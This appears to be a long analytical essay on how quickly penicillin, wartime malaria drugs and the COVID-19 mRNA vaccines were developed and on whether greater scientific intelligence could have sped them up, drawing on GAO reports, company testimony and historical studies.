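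Army doctors began larger tests in early 1943 at a hospital in Utah, where many wounded soldiers had infected fractures that older drugs had not helped. The doctors recorded results and side effects carefully, though not in a formal trial, and the Army was impressed enough to start treating another 200 men in New York in June. Hospitals received free penicillin in return for detailed case reports, and a panel eventually collected reports on more than 10,000 patients.

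Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, decided which civilians could have penicillin. Relatives begged him for it, but he asked for a full medical file from the patient's doctor and approved only cases in which other treatments had failed. This policy limited demand and probably also made the evidence for penicillin more persuasive, since many of these patients had little chance of recovering without it.

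Testing did not hold penicillin back for long. Once doctors had enough of the drug, they could learn quickly, because they could often see within days whether an infection was clearing. Doctors could learn some things only by treating people. According to Short, British doctors who tested penicillin on wounded soldiers in Cairo from July 1942 learned that starting treatment weeks after the injury was far too late. They moved later tests to hospitals near the front.

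### A thousand chemists try another route

The leaders of the American program did not expect mold to become the main source of penicillin. At first it produced little of the drug at great expense, and the product was full of impurities. Chemists on both sides of the Atlantic thought they could soon make penicillin from simpler chemicals. The medical committee favored this approach and put more money into it than into fermentation, according to Sampat. Bush wanted to continue with both. "Synthesis may make all this obsolete, but it may not," he wrote.

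The American program included nine companies, two universities and a USDA laboratory, and British groups worked alongside them. John Sheehan, a chemist who took part, later estimated that the wartime work involved at least 1,000 chemists. Some of the scientists who had promised results expected to need only months.

Chemists first had to work out penicillin's structure. In late 1943 Chain and Edward Abraham at Oxford proposed that the molecule contained an unusual ring of four atoms, but chemists at Merck could not confirm it. The British and American molds were also making slightly different penicillins, which complicated the work. The dispute ended in 1945, when Dorothy Hodgkin used X-rays to determine how the atoms were arranged.

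Meanwhile, chemists had made traces of synthetic penicillin. Merck reported a positive result in January 1944, and an Oxford group did the same in March. The amounts were so tiny that proving they were penicillin was difficult. Vincent du Vigneaud's group proved it by building radioactive sulfur into its product as a tracer and comparing the product with the natural drug, according to Time's *Man Made Penicillin*. By December 1945 nobody had a practical way to manufacture synthetic penicillin, and the US government withdrew its support. Sheehan, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the first full synthesis in 1957.

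This comparison seems to be evidence against intelligence as a way to save time. Many able chemists worked urgently on a clearly defined problem and produced almost nothing that could help a patient during the war, while people testing molds and building tanks solved the same supply problem. Hodgkin's work is especially strong evidence because a new measurement settled a question that experts had not settled by argument.

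The case is less clear than it looks, though. Gross and Sampat cite the difficulty of the chemistry, but also poor sharing between the British and American groups and a shortage of penicillin to experiment on, neither of which was a shortage of brainpower. Chemists took twelve years to get from the structure to the synthesis partly because cheap natural penicillin gave them much less reason to pursue it, so the delay makes the last step look harder than it was. The work also helped later chemists develop semisynthetic penicillins, which are new drugs made by altering the natural molecule.

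The effort to synthesize penicillin may even have slowed its production by fermentation, the method that succeeded. Some companies hesitated to build fermentation plants because a cheap synthetic drug would have made the plants worthless. A confident prediction that synthesis would fail might have been enough to get them built sooner.

### Fourteen thousand malaria drugs

The medical committee spent more than 20 percent of its budget on the search for a malaria drug, a much larger share than it spent on penicillin. The usual treatment was quinine, which comes from tree bark, and the United States lost nearly all its supply when Japan took Java in 1942. The obvious substitute was atabrine, a German drug that American companies had been selling since the early 1930s. But the American version caused stomach trouble and discolored the skin, and soldiers did not want to take it.

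The committee therefore paid for research on atabrine while looking for something better. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, according to Gross and Sampat. The committee kept a central survey of the results so laboratories would not duplicate each other's work or leave gaps. Companies could submit some compounds in confidence.

Soldiers ended up taking atabrine. By 1943 researchers had shown that it was reasonably safe and had worked out how to give it, and General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to use it. Malaria among the troops had fallen sharply by 1944. Sampat quotes a wartime historian's judgment that the loss of quinine would hardly have worried people if they had known as much about atabrine in 1941 as they did in 1944.

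The search also led to chloroquine, which became a major malaria treatment after the war. It too had been made earlier, by chemists at the German company I.G. Farben in 1934, but the company judged it too toxic and set it aside. American researchers returned to this family of compounds in 1943, after the Allies obtained samples of a close relative, sontochin, in North Africa. They tested chloroquine in people and found it safe enough to use, but the results came too late to help during the war.

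The two most important drugs from a search through 14,000 compounds were one that pharmacies already sold and one that a company had already rejected. Researchers lacked reliable knowledge of how either drug behaved in patients. A very good reader of the German research might have put both near the top of the list in 1941 and saved a great deal of screening, but somebody would still have had to test them in people to find the right dose and check the side effects.

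### Did penicillin need new ideas?

The penicillin program did need some new insight. In July 1941 nobody knew how to get a useful amount of penicillin from a deep tank, and the people who worked it out made real discoveries, though mostly by trying things. Raper's group could not have predicted from any theory available at the time that the best mold would be on a cantaloupe. Better reasoning might have improved the search, but somebody still had to grow each strain and measure what it produced. More lab space and more samples would probably have helped at least as much as more brilliant scientists.

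The relevant knowledge also existed in different places, and no one had combined it. While the Oxford team was growing mold in bedpans, Pfizer had more than fifteen years' experience with deep tanks, and the Peoria laboratory was working on corn steep liquor and other fermentation methods. Moyer needed only weeks to improve on Oxford's recipe. A scientist or an AI who knew both penicillin research and fermentation could have suggested trying the mold at a fermentation laboratory well before Florey's trip. That would have been a modest use of intelligence, but it might have saved a year or two.

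More time might have been saved in the years before 1938. One explanation for the delay is that penicillin was too hard to purify. Several capable people tried, including a professor of biochemistry, and *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that penicillin's instability raised serious doubts about whether it could ever be a medicine. Oxford also had at least one tool that Fleming's assistants lacked, a newly developed form of chromatography, which separates substances by passing them through a column of powder.

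The other explanation is that people were not paying attention. The Oxford team used chromatography to purify penicillin for patients, but crude extracts had been enough to cure an infection in mice. Heatley's extraction method used a common solvent and improvised equipment. The mold was not a secret either. According to *What's in a Name?*, Fleming sent a culture to a scientist in Germany during the 1930s, but nothing came of it. Scientists could seemingly have put penicillin to use years earlier, as Amodei argues about CRISPR.

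Lack of attention probably explains more of the delay, although not all of it. Fleming could have tried to treat an infected mouse in 1929, and a success would have given chemists a strong reason to persist. Even then, penicillin might have needed several years of work on mold strains and fermentation tanks, and in peacetime no War Production Board would have hurried the factories along.

Wartime Germany struggled to produce penicillin long after its discovery. Chemists at the Hoechst dye works started on it in 1942, two years after the Oxford group had published its mouse results. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, they could make only enough to dust on superficial wounds, and injectable penicillin did not appear until October, in very small amounts. Short attributes the slow start largely to Germany's commitment to its own sulfa drugs. German officials had also asked the Pasteur Institute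 in Paris for Fleming's strain, but the French gave them one that made no penicillin. Good chemists and an urgent need were not enough without the right mold and a reason to give penicillin priority. Germany was also losing the war by then, so the comparison cannot show how much each problem mattered.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about the 1930s. The notebooks of Raistrick and Fleming's assistants might show whether they stopped because they had run out of methods or saw no reason to continue. Historians could also check when each technique in the Oxford process first became available. If Heatley's extraction was already possible in 1929, the case that penicillin was held back by a lack of attention would be much stronger. Somebody could also still grow Fleming's strain by his methods, give the crude liquid to infected mice and see whether they survive. If they did, the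 test missing from the 1929 paper would have been enough to show that penicillin could be a medicine.

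## Where Operation Warp Speed saved time

After Fleming's paper, nine years passed before anyone seriously tried to turn penicillin into a medicine. With COVID-19, companies were working on vaccines within about two weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. The first vaccine received authorization after 326 days, while the fastest earlier vaccine had taken four years, according to *The need for speed* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds work on vaccines against epidemic diseases.

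### The calendar

*Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021) gives most of the dates for Moderna, the American company of which Hoge was president. BioNTech's *Project Lightspeed* gives most of the dates for the vaccine that the German company developed with Pfizer. Published dates for the release of the sequence range from January 10 to January 12, and the table counts from January 11, the date Moderna uses. Hoge gives only the month for the start of Moderna's phase 3 trial, but a federal contract to support it is dated July 25, so the table treats both phase 3 trials as starting on July 27.

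| Milestone in 2020 | Moderna | Days since last step | Pfizer/BioNTech | Days since last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence public | January 11 | | January 11 | |
| Work under way | January 13 (design final) | 2 | January 27 (project starts) | 16 |
| First human dose | March 16 | 63 | April 23 | 87 |
| Phase 3 starts | late July | 133 | July 27 | 95 |
| Final efficacy result | November 30 | 126 | November 18 | 114 |
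| US authorization | December 18 | 18 | December 11 | 23 |
| **Total** | | **342** | | **335** |
| First US use or delivery | second half of December | | December 14 | 3 |

Moderna designed its vaccine in two of the 342 days between the release of the virus's genetic sequence and the vaccine's emergency authorization in the United States. Its scientists had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and already knew which viral protein to use and how to package the RNA, so they mainly had to write a new sequence. A better designer could have saved two days at most. Moderna spent the next nine weeks making the vaccine and getting it into a trial. It finished its first batch for human use 25 days after the design. It shipped the first doses after 42 days, according to Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020), and the first volunteer received one three weeks later.

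BioNTech started later. Its co-founder Uğur Şahin read about the outbreak in *The Lancet* on January 24 and three days later told the staff to put all the company's resources into a vaccine, according to Projekt Lightspeed's *Using mRNA technology to produce a COVID-19 vaccine*. BioNTech then tested four candidates in people and chose its lead in July.

BioNTech's first volunteer received a dose 38 days after Moderna's, yet the FDA authorized the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine a week before Moderna's. BioNTech and Pfizer gained most of their time on Moderna between the first human dose and the start of phase 3, probably in part by merging phases. One of their trials covered phases 1 and 2 and the next covered phases 2 and 3, while Moderna ran three separate trials.

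Moderna took 277 days to get from first human dose to US authorization, and Pfizer and BioNTech took 232. The median clinical development time for infectious-disease medicines in Europe is 7.3 years, roughly ten times as long.

### How testing went faster

GAO concluded in February 2021 that COVID-19 vaccine development "generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations." It had sent the six companies in the program a questionnaire based on the health department's nine-level scale for rating how close a medical product is to general use. The companies told GAO that the main difference from normal times was the compressed schedule.

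This finding is good evidence that the companies did the usual kinds of work, but weaker evidence that they did it in the usual way. The scale does not measure pace, and it requires certain laboratory standards only "as appropriate," so a company could change a lot and still count as traditional. For four of the six vaccines, GAO also had to rely partly on the companies' own statements.

At least half of the six companies began phase 1 without completing some of the animal safety and efficacy studies that normally come first. They ran these studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from other vaccines built on the same platform. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of its platform and decided it needed no new ones for COVID-19. Some animal studies were still going on in January 2021, when the vaccines being studied were in late-stage trials.

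Experience with a platform also helped companies choose a dose. At least half of them based their phase 1 doses partly on animal results or on other vaccines that used the same platform. One company skipped the search for the smallest effective dose and chose the one most likely to succeed, knowing it might be higher than necessary.

A high dose saves testing time but uses more vaccine per person. In May 2020 Moderna and Lonza, a contract manufacturer, hoped to make up to a billion doses a year, assuming 50 micrograms per dose. But Moderna planned to start phase 3 based on results from people who had received 100 micrograms (Moderna 2020). At that dose, the same amount of material would make half as many doses.

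Companies shortened the pauses between trials. One company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but that it took three weeks for its COVID-19 vaccine. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing its phase 1 trial.

The companies still waited for some results. All six collected early safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials. Moderna's list of what it needed for phase 3 included:

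- safety and immune responses in phase 1 volunteers after their second dose
- a safety report on the phase 2 trial from its monitoring committee
- animal tests showing that the vaccine protected against infection and did not make the disease worse.

Moderna had enrolled all 600 of its phase 2 volunteers by July 8 and began phase 3 later that month. The trials overlapped but kept the most important order, since researchers looked at the vaccine's effects in a few dozen people before giving it to 30,000.

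Enrollment was very fast. The Pfizer trial had 43,661 participants by November 13, 109 days after it began, according to Pfizer (2020). That is about 400 a day. A typical trial took 16.3 months to enroll in 2025. Widespread infection, which Fauci pointed to, also helped the trials finish quickly.

Regulators also accepted data before the trials ended. BioNTech and Pfizer began sending data to European, Canadian and British regulators between October 6 and 9, about six weeks before the final result, and kept sending more. Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2, two weeks after that result. Pfizer (2021) lists "near real-time" contact with regulators among the reasons for its speed, along with testing several designs at once and letting its teams make decisions quickly.

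The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine 23 days after its final trial result and Moderna's 18 days after, compared with a usual review of about ten months. But these were emergency authorizations, based on a median of about two months of safety follow-up. An application for a full license usually includes at least six months.

Cutting a six-month pause to three weeks and a ten-month review to about three weeks saves a little over 14 months, which is a small part of the difference between 7.3 years and eight or nine months. Most of the rest probably came from trials that enrolled participants and finished unusually fast, and from companies that never had to stop between trials to look for money.

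### Making doses before the results

Moderna began expanding production before its vaccine was approved. It announced its agreement with Lonza on May 1, less than seven weeks after the first human dose. Pfizer said that month that it would spend $150 million to make room in four of its plants, partly by paying outside contractors to make more of its existing medicines. This account comes from *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022), a study by an economist who collected the public versions of the US vaccine contracts. BioNTech had to scale up its laboratory process 100,000-fold, according to Projekt Lightspeed.

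At-risk spending let manufacturing start before authorization, so production did not delay the first doses. Americans began receiving the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine three days after the FDA authorized it, and Moderna delivered 17.8 million doses in the last two weeks of December. If Moderna had waited for its authorization before looking for a manufacturer, it would have started more than seven months later.

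Factories also needed supplies, and vaccine makers around the world were competing for the same ones. Staff at one plant told GAO they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that were normally ready to ship within a week. The government's main tool for getting supplies faster was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It lets officials attach a priority rating to a contract, which requires suppliers to fill that order before unrated ones without charging more for it. The company with the rated contract must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. By December 2020, officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies.

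*Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, presents the act's priority ratings as a boost for the program, and they did help the companies that had them. But a rating mostly changes who gets scarce supplies first, so someone else has to wait. Catalent, which filled vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, had to break a contract for filling vials of a thyroid eye disease drug.

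The program also helped in more ordinary ways. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the Defense Department lent 16 people to do quality control at two sites. This work required no new science, but a plant cannot ship vaccine until workers have installed the equipment and checked the product.

### Six candidates and their contracts

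Operation Warp Speed signed contracts with companies rather than making vaccines itself. Its officials wanted vaccine candidates that had strong early data and could start phase 3 trials between July and November 2020. They also wanted manufacturing methods that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

The six candidates used three of the four platforms that officials considered. Two of the platforms, messenger RNA and a harmless virus that carries the gene for the spike protein into cells, had not been used before in a licensed vaccine, according to GAO. The third uses purified protein, in this case the spike protein, and was already familiar from vaccines such as the one for hepatitis B.

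The contract totals below come from adding up the awards that Bown lists for 2020.

| Candidate | Platform | US contracts in 2020, $ billion | Result by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | messenger RNA | 4.1 | US authorization December 18, 2020 |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | messenger RNA | 4.0 | US authorization December 11, 2020 |
| Sanofi/GSK | purified protein | 2.1 | no US authorization |
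| Johnson & Johnson | carrier virus | 2.0 | US authorization February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | purified protein | 1.7 | no US authorization |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | carrier virus | 1.6 | no US authorization, but large-scale production abroad |

Sanofi/GSK was the only one of the six that had not reached phase 3 by the end of January 2021. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose, but manufacturing failures at a contractor's plant badly reduced its American supply. The government also gave $38 million to a seventh candidate, from Merck and the nonprofit IAVI. This candidate used the fourth platform, a live virus that can reproduce, and Merck dropped it after a disappointing phase 1 trial.

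The contracts in the table total about $15.5 billion, compared with $13 billion in GAO's count and the $18 billion Bown gives elsewhere for the six candidates. Part of the difference may come from money the government would owe only if a vaccine succeeded. About a third of the $15.5 billion was for vaccines that the FDA had not authorized by the end of 2021.

It is hard to say how much of the money went into early manufacturing. The public radio network Michigan Public (2021) points out that the contracts combined manufacturing with research and bulk purchases.

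The Moderna and Pfizer contracts divided the risk differently. The government funded Moderna's trials and factories as the work went along, and in August 2020 it ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each. It offered $3 more per dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021, a bonus worth up to $300 million. Pfizer's first order, in July, guaranteed it a buyer for 100 million doses at $19.50 each. But the government would pay only for doses delivered after authorization, so Pfizer would receive nothing under the contract if its vaccine failed.

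### The missed target

The program met its January 2021 deadline for the first doses. But companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of that month, about a fifth of the program's goal of 300 million, and GAO reported in February that the program had not yet met that goal. According to Bown, more than 250 million doses were available in the United States by the end of April. Pfizer and Moderna alone had supplied over 360 million by the end of June, so the total must have passed 300 million in May or June.

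At-risk spending was supposed to provide plenty of doses at authorization, as Michigan Public explains, but several things got in the way. Most of the world's vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic. Vaccine production also tends to build up gradually, and too few plants could put vaccine into sterile vials. Hoge told Congress in February 2021 that filling vials was one of the things holding Moderna back.

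The companies solved part of this problem with better methods. John Young, Pfizer's chief business officer, told Congress that the company expected to go from 4 or 5 million doses a week in early February to more than 13 million by mid-March (Young 2021, *Written Testimony of John Young*). Pfizer doubled the size of its batches, got more vaccine from each one and used faster laboratory tests to release them. The FDA also let Pfizer count six doses in each vial. Moderna proposed putting up to 15 doses in a vial, which would get more vaccine through the same filling lines.

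Most of these gains came from engineers learning how to run a new process, although Pfizer also added production lines and contractors. Extra intelligence could have helped at this stage, probably more than in the two days of vaccine design. But the engineers needed working production lines to learn from, which existed early because they were funded before the trial results.

So the trials determined when the first few million doses became available, but manufacturing determined how long it took to reach the 200 millionth.

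### How much credit does the program deserve?

Allison (2020), in *Who Made the Vaccine Possible?*, gives drug companies and Operation Warp Speed "the vast bulk of the credit." American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed* calls the program a triumph of industrial policy, meaning deliberate government support for an industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagrees. It argues that Pfizer shows what would have happened without the program, because the company refused government money for development and still produced the first vaccine.

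Vaccine development was already under way when the government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020 (day 125), seven months before the first US authorization. The vaccines had been designed, Moderna had been testing its vaccine in people for two months, and BioNTech (2020) had announced the first US doses of its own on May 5. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, write that the program cut the usual ten years of vaccine development to ten months, but it can't account for all of that reduction because some of the work came before it.

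The federal government did more than Operation Warp Speed alone. The National Institutes of Health worked with Moderna from January and ran the phase 1 trial of its vaccine. In April the health department's emergency research office committed up to $483 million to Moderna. Officials later counted that award as part of Operation Warp Speed.

Operation Warp Speed did not get Moderna into phase 3 sooner than the company already intended. On May 12, three days before the government announced the program, Moderna presented slides that listed "early summer 2020" as the planned start of phase 3, but the trial began in late July. The program may well have prevented a longer delay, because Moderna's plan was optimistic and somebody had to pay for a trial of 30,000 people. In July, the government committed up to another $472 million to that trial.

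Pfizer is the best evidence that the program made little difference to the date of the first vaccine. Young (2021) says in *Pathway to Protection* that Pfizer paid all its own development costs and had put more than $1 billion at risk. The government's first order came less than a week before phase 3 began. By then the company had done the early trials and started preparing its factories. The order removed the risk of having a good vaccine and no buyer, but that risk was small during a pandemic.

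Still, Pfizer is a poor guide to what would have happened to other vaccine makers. It was a huge company with its own factories and plenty of cash, whereas Moderna had never sold a product and had no commercial-scale manufacturing. The Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine also received public money: BioNTech got €475 million from the German government and the European Union for late trials and manufacturing. Cato replies that the German money arrived only in September, after the vaccine was already in production. That is a fair point about the timing of development, but the vaccine was still not a purely private project.

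Priority ratings probably slowed Pfizer down. It had refused a rated contract in July, and companies with ratings then got supplies ahead of it. Cato quotes Slaoui, the program's chief adviser, as saying that Pfizer would end up "at the bottom of the queue." Pfizer eventually asked for help and received a rating with its second order in December. Bown thinks other companies' priority access may have caused Pfizer's supply problems, but nobody seems to have worked out how many fewer doses Pfizer made as a result.

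The program helped vaccine supply more than vaccine development. By the end of February 2021, American plants had provided 55 million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 48 million of Pfizer's. The United States was the first economy outside China to reach 100 million doses. Bown credits at-risk investment, including the program's contracts, with at least part of this lead. Without federal money, Moderna would probably have had fewer doses ready, and the United States might have relied mostly on Pfizer that winter.

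The European Union passed total US production in May 2021, and India passed it in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants 1 billion. The US contracts aimed to vaccinate Americans, so falling behind was not exactly a failure of the program, but it shows that other places could produce vaccine on a huge scale. The White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20* credits the program with an early American lead in vaccination among large economies. Early supply must have helped, but a country's vaccination rate also depends on who gets the doses its factories make.

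Without Operation Warp Speed, the first American vaccination would probably have happened at about the same time, but Moderna's vaccine would probably have come later and in smaller amounts. In May 2020, however, nobody knew that Pfizer's vaccine would work. Paying for several candidates was partly insurance against failure, which can be worth buying even if it turns out not to be needed.

Comparing vaccines inside and outside the program would not show whether it saved time, because it chose candidates partly for looking likely to be quick. The COVID-19 vaccines that CEPI (2022) examined took between 326 and 706 days from sequence to authorization, and the two fastest American ones were near the bottom of that range. They might have been faster than the others even without the program.

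A better test of development speed would compare each company's internal schedules from just before and just after it signed a government contract. If the planned dates for phase 3 became earlier, or if the first schedule included a pause to raise money, the contract saved time. The companies would have to share those schedules. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) noted that the official review of the program initially had no plan to ask for the companies' views. The health department later said that it had gathered them.

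The best way to judge the program's effect on supply may be to compare factories making the same vaccine. Plants in the United States and Switzerland made the main ingredient of Moderna's vaccine, and plants in Michigan and Belgium produced Pfizer's. Researchers could compare when each plant received its funding and equipment and when it produced its first good batch. They would need to account for European plants' dependence on American supplies, which US priority orders could delay. If the American plants started sooner only because the European ones were waiting for filters and plastic bags, the program would deserve less credit for speeding up the world's supply.

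## How much depended on earlier discoveries?

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because other scientists had already worked out how to get fragile RNA past the immune system and into human cells, and how to make those cells produce the viral protein in a shape that provokes useful antibodies. These solutions took decades, and most came from people working on other diseases.

### Three discoveries behind the two-day design

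Laboratory-made RNA injected into animals set off a reaction that usually destroyed it (Medical Xpress, 2023). Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found that slightly changing one of RNA's building blocks, called nucleosides, hid it from the immune system. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) dates the discovery to 2005, after more than a decade of work. By 2008 Karikó and Weissman had shown that a modified nucleoside called pseudouridine also made the RNA more stable. The Nobel Assembly (2023) called their discoveries critical to the COVID-19 vaccines when it gave them that year's prize in medicine.

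A COVID-19 vaccine from the German company CureVac provides a rough check on that judgment. CureVac left the vaccine's RNA unmodified, and it was only 48 percent effective in a 2021 trial, compared with about 95 percent for Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines in earlier trials. But CureVac also used a much smaller dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants of the virus, so the missing modification may explain only part of the gap.

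A fatty particle called a lipid nanoparticle carries the RNA into a cell and keeps it from breaking down on the way. These particles grew out of liposomes, fatty bubbles that scientists discovered in the 1960s and first combined with messenger RNA in 1978. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia did much of the later work, with substantial Canadian government funding. The first medicine to deliver RNA this way was approved in 2018 for a rare inherited nerve disease.

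The last discovery concerned the spike protein, which changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike's pre-fusion shape, but a spike on its own tends to change to its post-fusion shape.

Researchers learned this from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common virus that can be dangerous for babies. An RSV vaccine failed badly in 1966, and some vaccinated children became sicker when they later caught the virus. In 2013 researchers identified the shape that RSV's fusion protein has before it meets a cell and realized that this shape made a better vaccine target. Barney Graham at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Jason McLellan at the University of Texas and others applied the idea to coronaviruses. By 2017 they had found they could lock the spike protein of MERS, a deadly coronavirus first identified in 2012, in its earlier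 shape by replacing two of the protein's amino acids with proline, which is unusually stiff. The same two changes worked on related coronaviruses.

Some of the same scientists then tested the locked MERS spike in a messenger RNA vaccine (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine design enabled by prototype pathogen preparedness*). In mice, the locked spike provoked a stronger response than the natural one, and a spike anchored in the cell's membrane did better than one the cell released. Two doses of 0.1 micrograms protected mice from a lethal infection. Doses a tenth as large protected them only partly but did not make the disease worse, a risk researchers had worried about since the RSV failure.

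Within 24 hours of the new virus's sequence becoming public, the group used a computer to make the same two changes to the virus's spike, without running an experiment to check them. Production for the human trial began within five days.

The two-proline design could have been improved. According to *Proscan*, a paper on a protein-design tool, researchers later used the structure of the new virus's spike to find four more prolines that made it even more stable. A better designer might have found these in January 2020, and a more stable spike might have allowed smaller doses, but it would hardly have made the first dose available sooner.

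### Was the technology ready?

In *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how mature each vaccine technology was by 2019. They counted the papers published on each one and fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the running total. They call a technology established at the point where the curve's growth slows most sharply. The slowdown probably occurs because experiments have begun to produce fewer surprises. In earlier work on drugs, the group had found that few targeted therapies succeeded before that point.

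Researchers had published only 767 papers on messenger RNA vaccines, compared with 21,742 on vaccines made from synthetic proteins. But the messenger RNA vaccines still reached Americans before the protein ones.

Manufacturing is part of the reason. Corbett and colleagues say that preparing cells and making a protein for human trials typically takes more than a year, while RNA takes weeks. Kiszewski and colleagues also suggest that a vaccine was an easy first use of the technology, because a patient's cells need to make only a little protein for a short time. Replacing a protein that a patient lacks would require much more of it, repeatedly. They caution that nobody had previously used their model on vaccines.

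A weaker version of the earlier-knowledge view still holds. Scientists needed only enough knowledge for one fairly undemanding use, and the crash program helped finish a technology that was nearly ready. Experience with the technology still mattered. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to produce a messenger RNA vaccine quickly, and credits years of research and trials on other diseases for much of the difference. Government support also helped, and a comparison of three companies cannot separate its effect from that of experience.

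### What the earlier work cost

Estimates of the public money behind the vaccines range from hundreds of millions of dollars to many billions.

| Source | What it counts | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lalani and colleagues | US funding directly related to messenger RNA COVID-19 vaccines | 1985–2019 | $337 million |
| Kiszewski and colleagues | NIH funding linked to papers on coronavirus vaccines | 2000–2019 | $767 million |
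| Kiszewski and colleagues | NIH funding linked to papers on messenger RNA vaccines | 2000–2019 | $943 million |
| Kiszewski and colleagues | NIH funding linked to papers on ten vaccine technologies | 2000–2019 | $17.2 billion |

The largest figure includes older methods, such as killed viruses, that the messenger RNA vaccines did not use. But even for messenger RNA alone, the two groups' estimates of NIH funding differ widely. Lalani and colleagues attribute $116 million of their $337 million total to NIH, about an eighth of the other group's figure. The rest came from the Defense Department and from the health department's emergency research office, which had paid Moderna to develop a Zika vaccine.

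The gap comes from how the two studies chose grants. Lalani and colleagues started with 121 patents, identified 205 scientists behind the key inventions, and traced their papers to 2,676 NIH grants. They kept the 34 that were directly about one of the inventions and set aside another 603, worth $5.9 billion, as only indirectly related. Kiszewski and colleagues searched for every paper on a topic and added up the annual costs of the NIH projects that the papers acknowledged. A large project could therefore count in full even if messenger RNA was a small part of it.

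Lalani and colleagues think their own figure is probably a substantial underestimate. It also leaves out private investment and the Canadian and German governments.

The low figure is a fair measure of the money that went directly to the ideas that worked. It averages less than $10 million a year, while the US government later spent $29.2 billion buying the doses. But nobody in 1990 could have funded only the 34 useful grants, because nobody knew which they would be. The higher estimate, in the billions, is a better guide for a government deciding how much to spend on being ready.

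Modified RNA probably could have come sooner, since Amodei is right that its inventors struggled for support. The spike work would have been harder to speed up, because electron microscopes became good enough to show coronavirus spikes in detail only in the 2010s. Interest in coronaviruses also came and went. NIH funding linked to coronavirus vaccines peaked in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, and fell until 2013. It peaked again in 2015, after MERS appeared, and then dropped quickly. Two MERS vaccines reached phase 1 trials before the disease became too rare for further testing.

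### The HIV vaccine

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that a vaccine against the virus that causes AIDS would be ready for testing within two years. Nobody yet knew the many reasons this would be so difficult, as Harris (2021) notes in *The Repeated Setbacks of HIV Vaccine Development Laid the Groundwork for SARS-CoV-2*.

Older vaccines mostly used a killed or weakened virus to imitate an infection from which people recover. Researchers thought this too risky for HIV, because a virus that survived the process could lie dormant in the body for years. They also couldn't study people who had recovered to learn what a vaccine should do. amfAR's *Another HIV Vaccine Failure* reports that scientists have not documented any case of the immune system clearing HIV.

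HIV also mutates extremely fast. By one estimate that Harris cites, it varies more inside one patient than influenza does across the world in a season. Sugars that help it evade antibodies make up about half of its weight. The COVID-19 virus has a sugar coating too, but it covers only about 40 percent of the protein surface and leaves the spike exposed.

Companies and governments tried to develop an HIV vaccine anyway. Two vaccines called AIDSVAX used a purified protein from the surface of HIV. One trial enrolled more than 5,400 people in the United States and the Netherlands, and another enrolled more than 2,500 in Bangkok. Meanwhile, investors were preparing a $122 million venture to make over 200 million doses a year. Both vaccines produced antibodies, but neither prevented infection.

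A later trial tested an AIDSVAX protein combined with a harmless bird virus. The combination reduced infections by 31 percent, the best result so far. Researchers tested a version of it on more than 5,400 people in South Africa, but stopped in February 2020, when the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups had about the same number of infections. Two more large trials, of a different design, failed in 2021 and 2023.

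Kiszewski and colleagues counted about $9.2 billion in NIH spending on HIV vaccine research between 2000 and 2019, almost ten times what it spent on messenger RNA vaccines. Carl Dieffenbach, who ran NIH's AIDS division, told POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that the division had spent about $15 billion over 20 years, "easily a third" of it on vaccines, which would be at least about $5 billion. On either figure, lack of money was not the main obstacle to an HIV vaccine. Vaccines for Ebola and dengue won approval after NIH had put far less into published research on them.

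The spending on HIV vaccine research did help with COVID-19. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine used a carrier virus that researchers had developed partly for HIV. AVAC's *Can Unprecedented Success in COVID Vaccine Development Boost Prospects for an HIV* also credits HIV research networks with helping to run the COVID-19 trials. Harris goes further and argues that the repeated failures of HIV vaccines were a critical stimulus for the technologies that later worked. He makes a good case that knowledge passed from HIV research to COVID-19 research. It is harder to show that the COVID-19 vaccines needed that knowledge, and the locked spike drew more on RSV research.

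No HIV vaccine has been licensed as of 2026. One promising approach uses a series of different shots to guide the immune system step by step toward making antibodies that work against many strains. In an early trial, the first shot activated the right kind of immune cell in 35 of the 36 people who received it, but nobody has shown that the full series protects anyone. In 2025 NIH decided to end funding for the two main research groups working on such vaccines. Drugs now provide some of the protection a vaccine would. In June 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, for HIV prevention after it stopped nearly all infections in its trials.

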